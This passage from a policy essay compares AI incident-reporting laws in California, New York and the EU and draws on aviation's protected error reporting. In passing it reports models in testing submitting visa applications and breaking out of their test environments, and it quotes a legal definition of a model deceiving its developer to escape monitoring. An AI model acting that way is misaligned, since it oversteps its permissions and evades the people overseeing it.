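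In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that an incident at Anthropic had prompted the instruction. A State Department spokesman said that a model in testing had submitted visa applications. A government can want to know about such an incident even if it injured no one.

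Three governments had already written duties into law. The table gives their main terms as enacted.

| Law | When a developer must report a serious incident | What it must do about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
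| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, normally use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions |

Under all of these laws, the developer ordinarily still chooses its evaluator. California does not require a developer to have one, though a company that used none must disclose that. The EU comes closest to Gujarat's new rules, because the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of this size.

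The definition of an incident limits what these duties can reveal. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Separate wording covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into a stranger's computer during a badly configured test, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, might fall under neither. A narrow definition saves companies from reporting every strange output and officials from reading those reports, but it also excludes many of the near misses from which engineers could learn with the least harm.

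The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and detects eight, while another has 20 and detects four. If both report everything they find, the safer and more careful company will appear twice as dangerous. A regulator that punished companies in proportion to their reports would encourage them to search less. Anthropic widened its search for break-ins after its first search missed a case, but a company that expected a fine for each discovery might not have done so.

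### Reporting without punishment

Airlines faced this problem decades ago. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had recently begun encouraging its crews to report such incidents, and it warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

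American pilots have been able to report their errors to NASA since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected aviation staff who reported their mistakes, and in the following year its air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports, up from about 15. Most of the increase presumably came from mistakes that controllers would previously have kept quiet about.

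The increase shows that pilots disclose more errors when they are protected. It does not by itself show that flying became safer, and some of the extra reports were probably trivial. Pilots also have a motive that AI developers may lack, because pilots are usually on board if their plane crashes.

AI developers have had a case similar to the United warning. Mascellino notes that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has disclosed a break-out during testing. With a confidential channel between them, the companies might each have checked their internet connections after the first case. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings could provide such a channel if the companies' lawyers let staff speak frankly.

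The American task force has been sterner, warning developers that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If this means that the government will punish companies for hiding incidents, it is compatible with the lesson from aviation. But companies may try less hard to find incidents if they think the government will punish them for having any.

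Full immunity would be a mistake too. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because accurate reports could lead to penalties, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Without that threat, honest audits might have made the records more accurate without reducing pollution. People harmed by a failure also have a claim to compensation, even if the company reported it promptly.

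Regulators can avoid much of the conflict by treating employees and companies differently. California's law protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. A regulator can also require the company to repair the fault and impose a much larger penalty for concealing it. The law should protect engineers who tell colleagues about a failure, as one at Cruise did within hours of the crash, and heavily penalize companies whose managers leave that failure out of the report.
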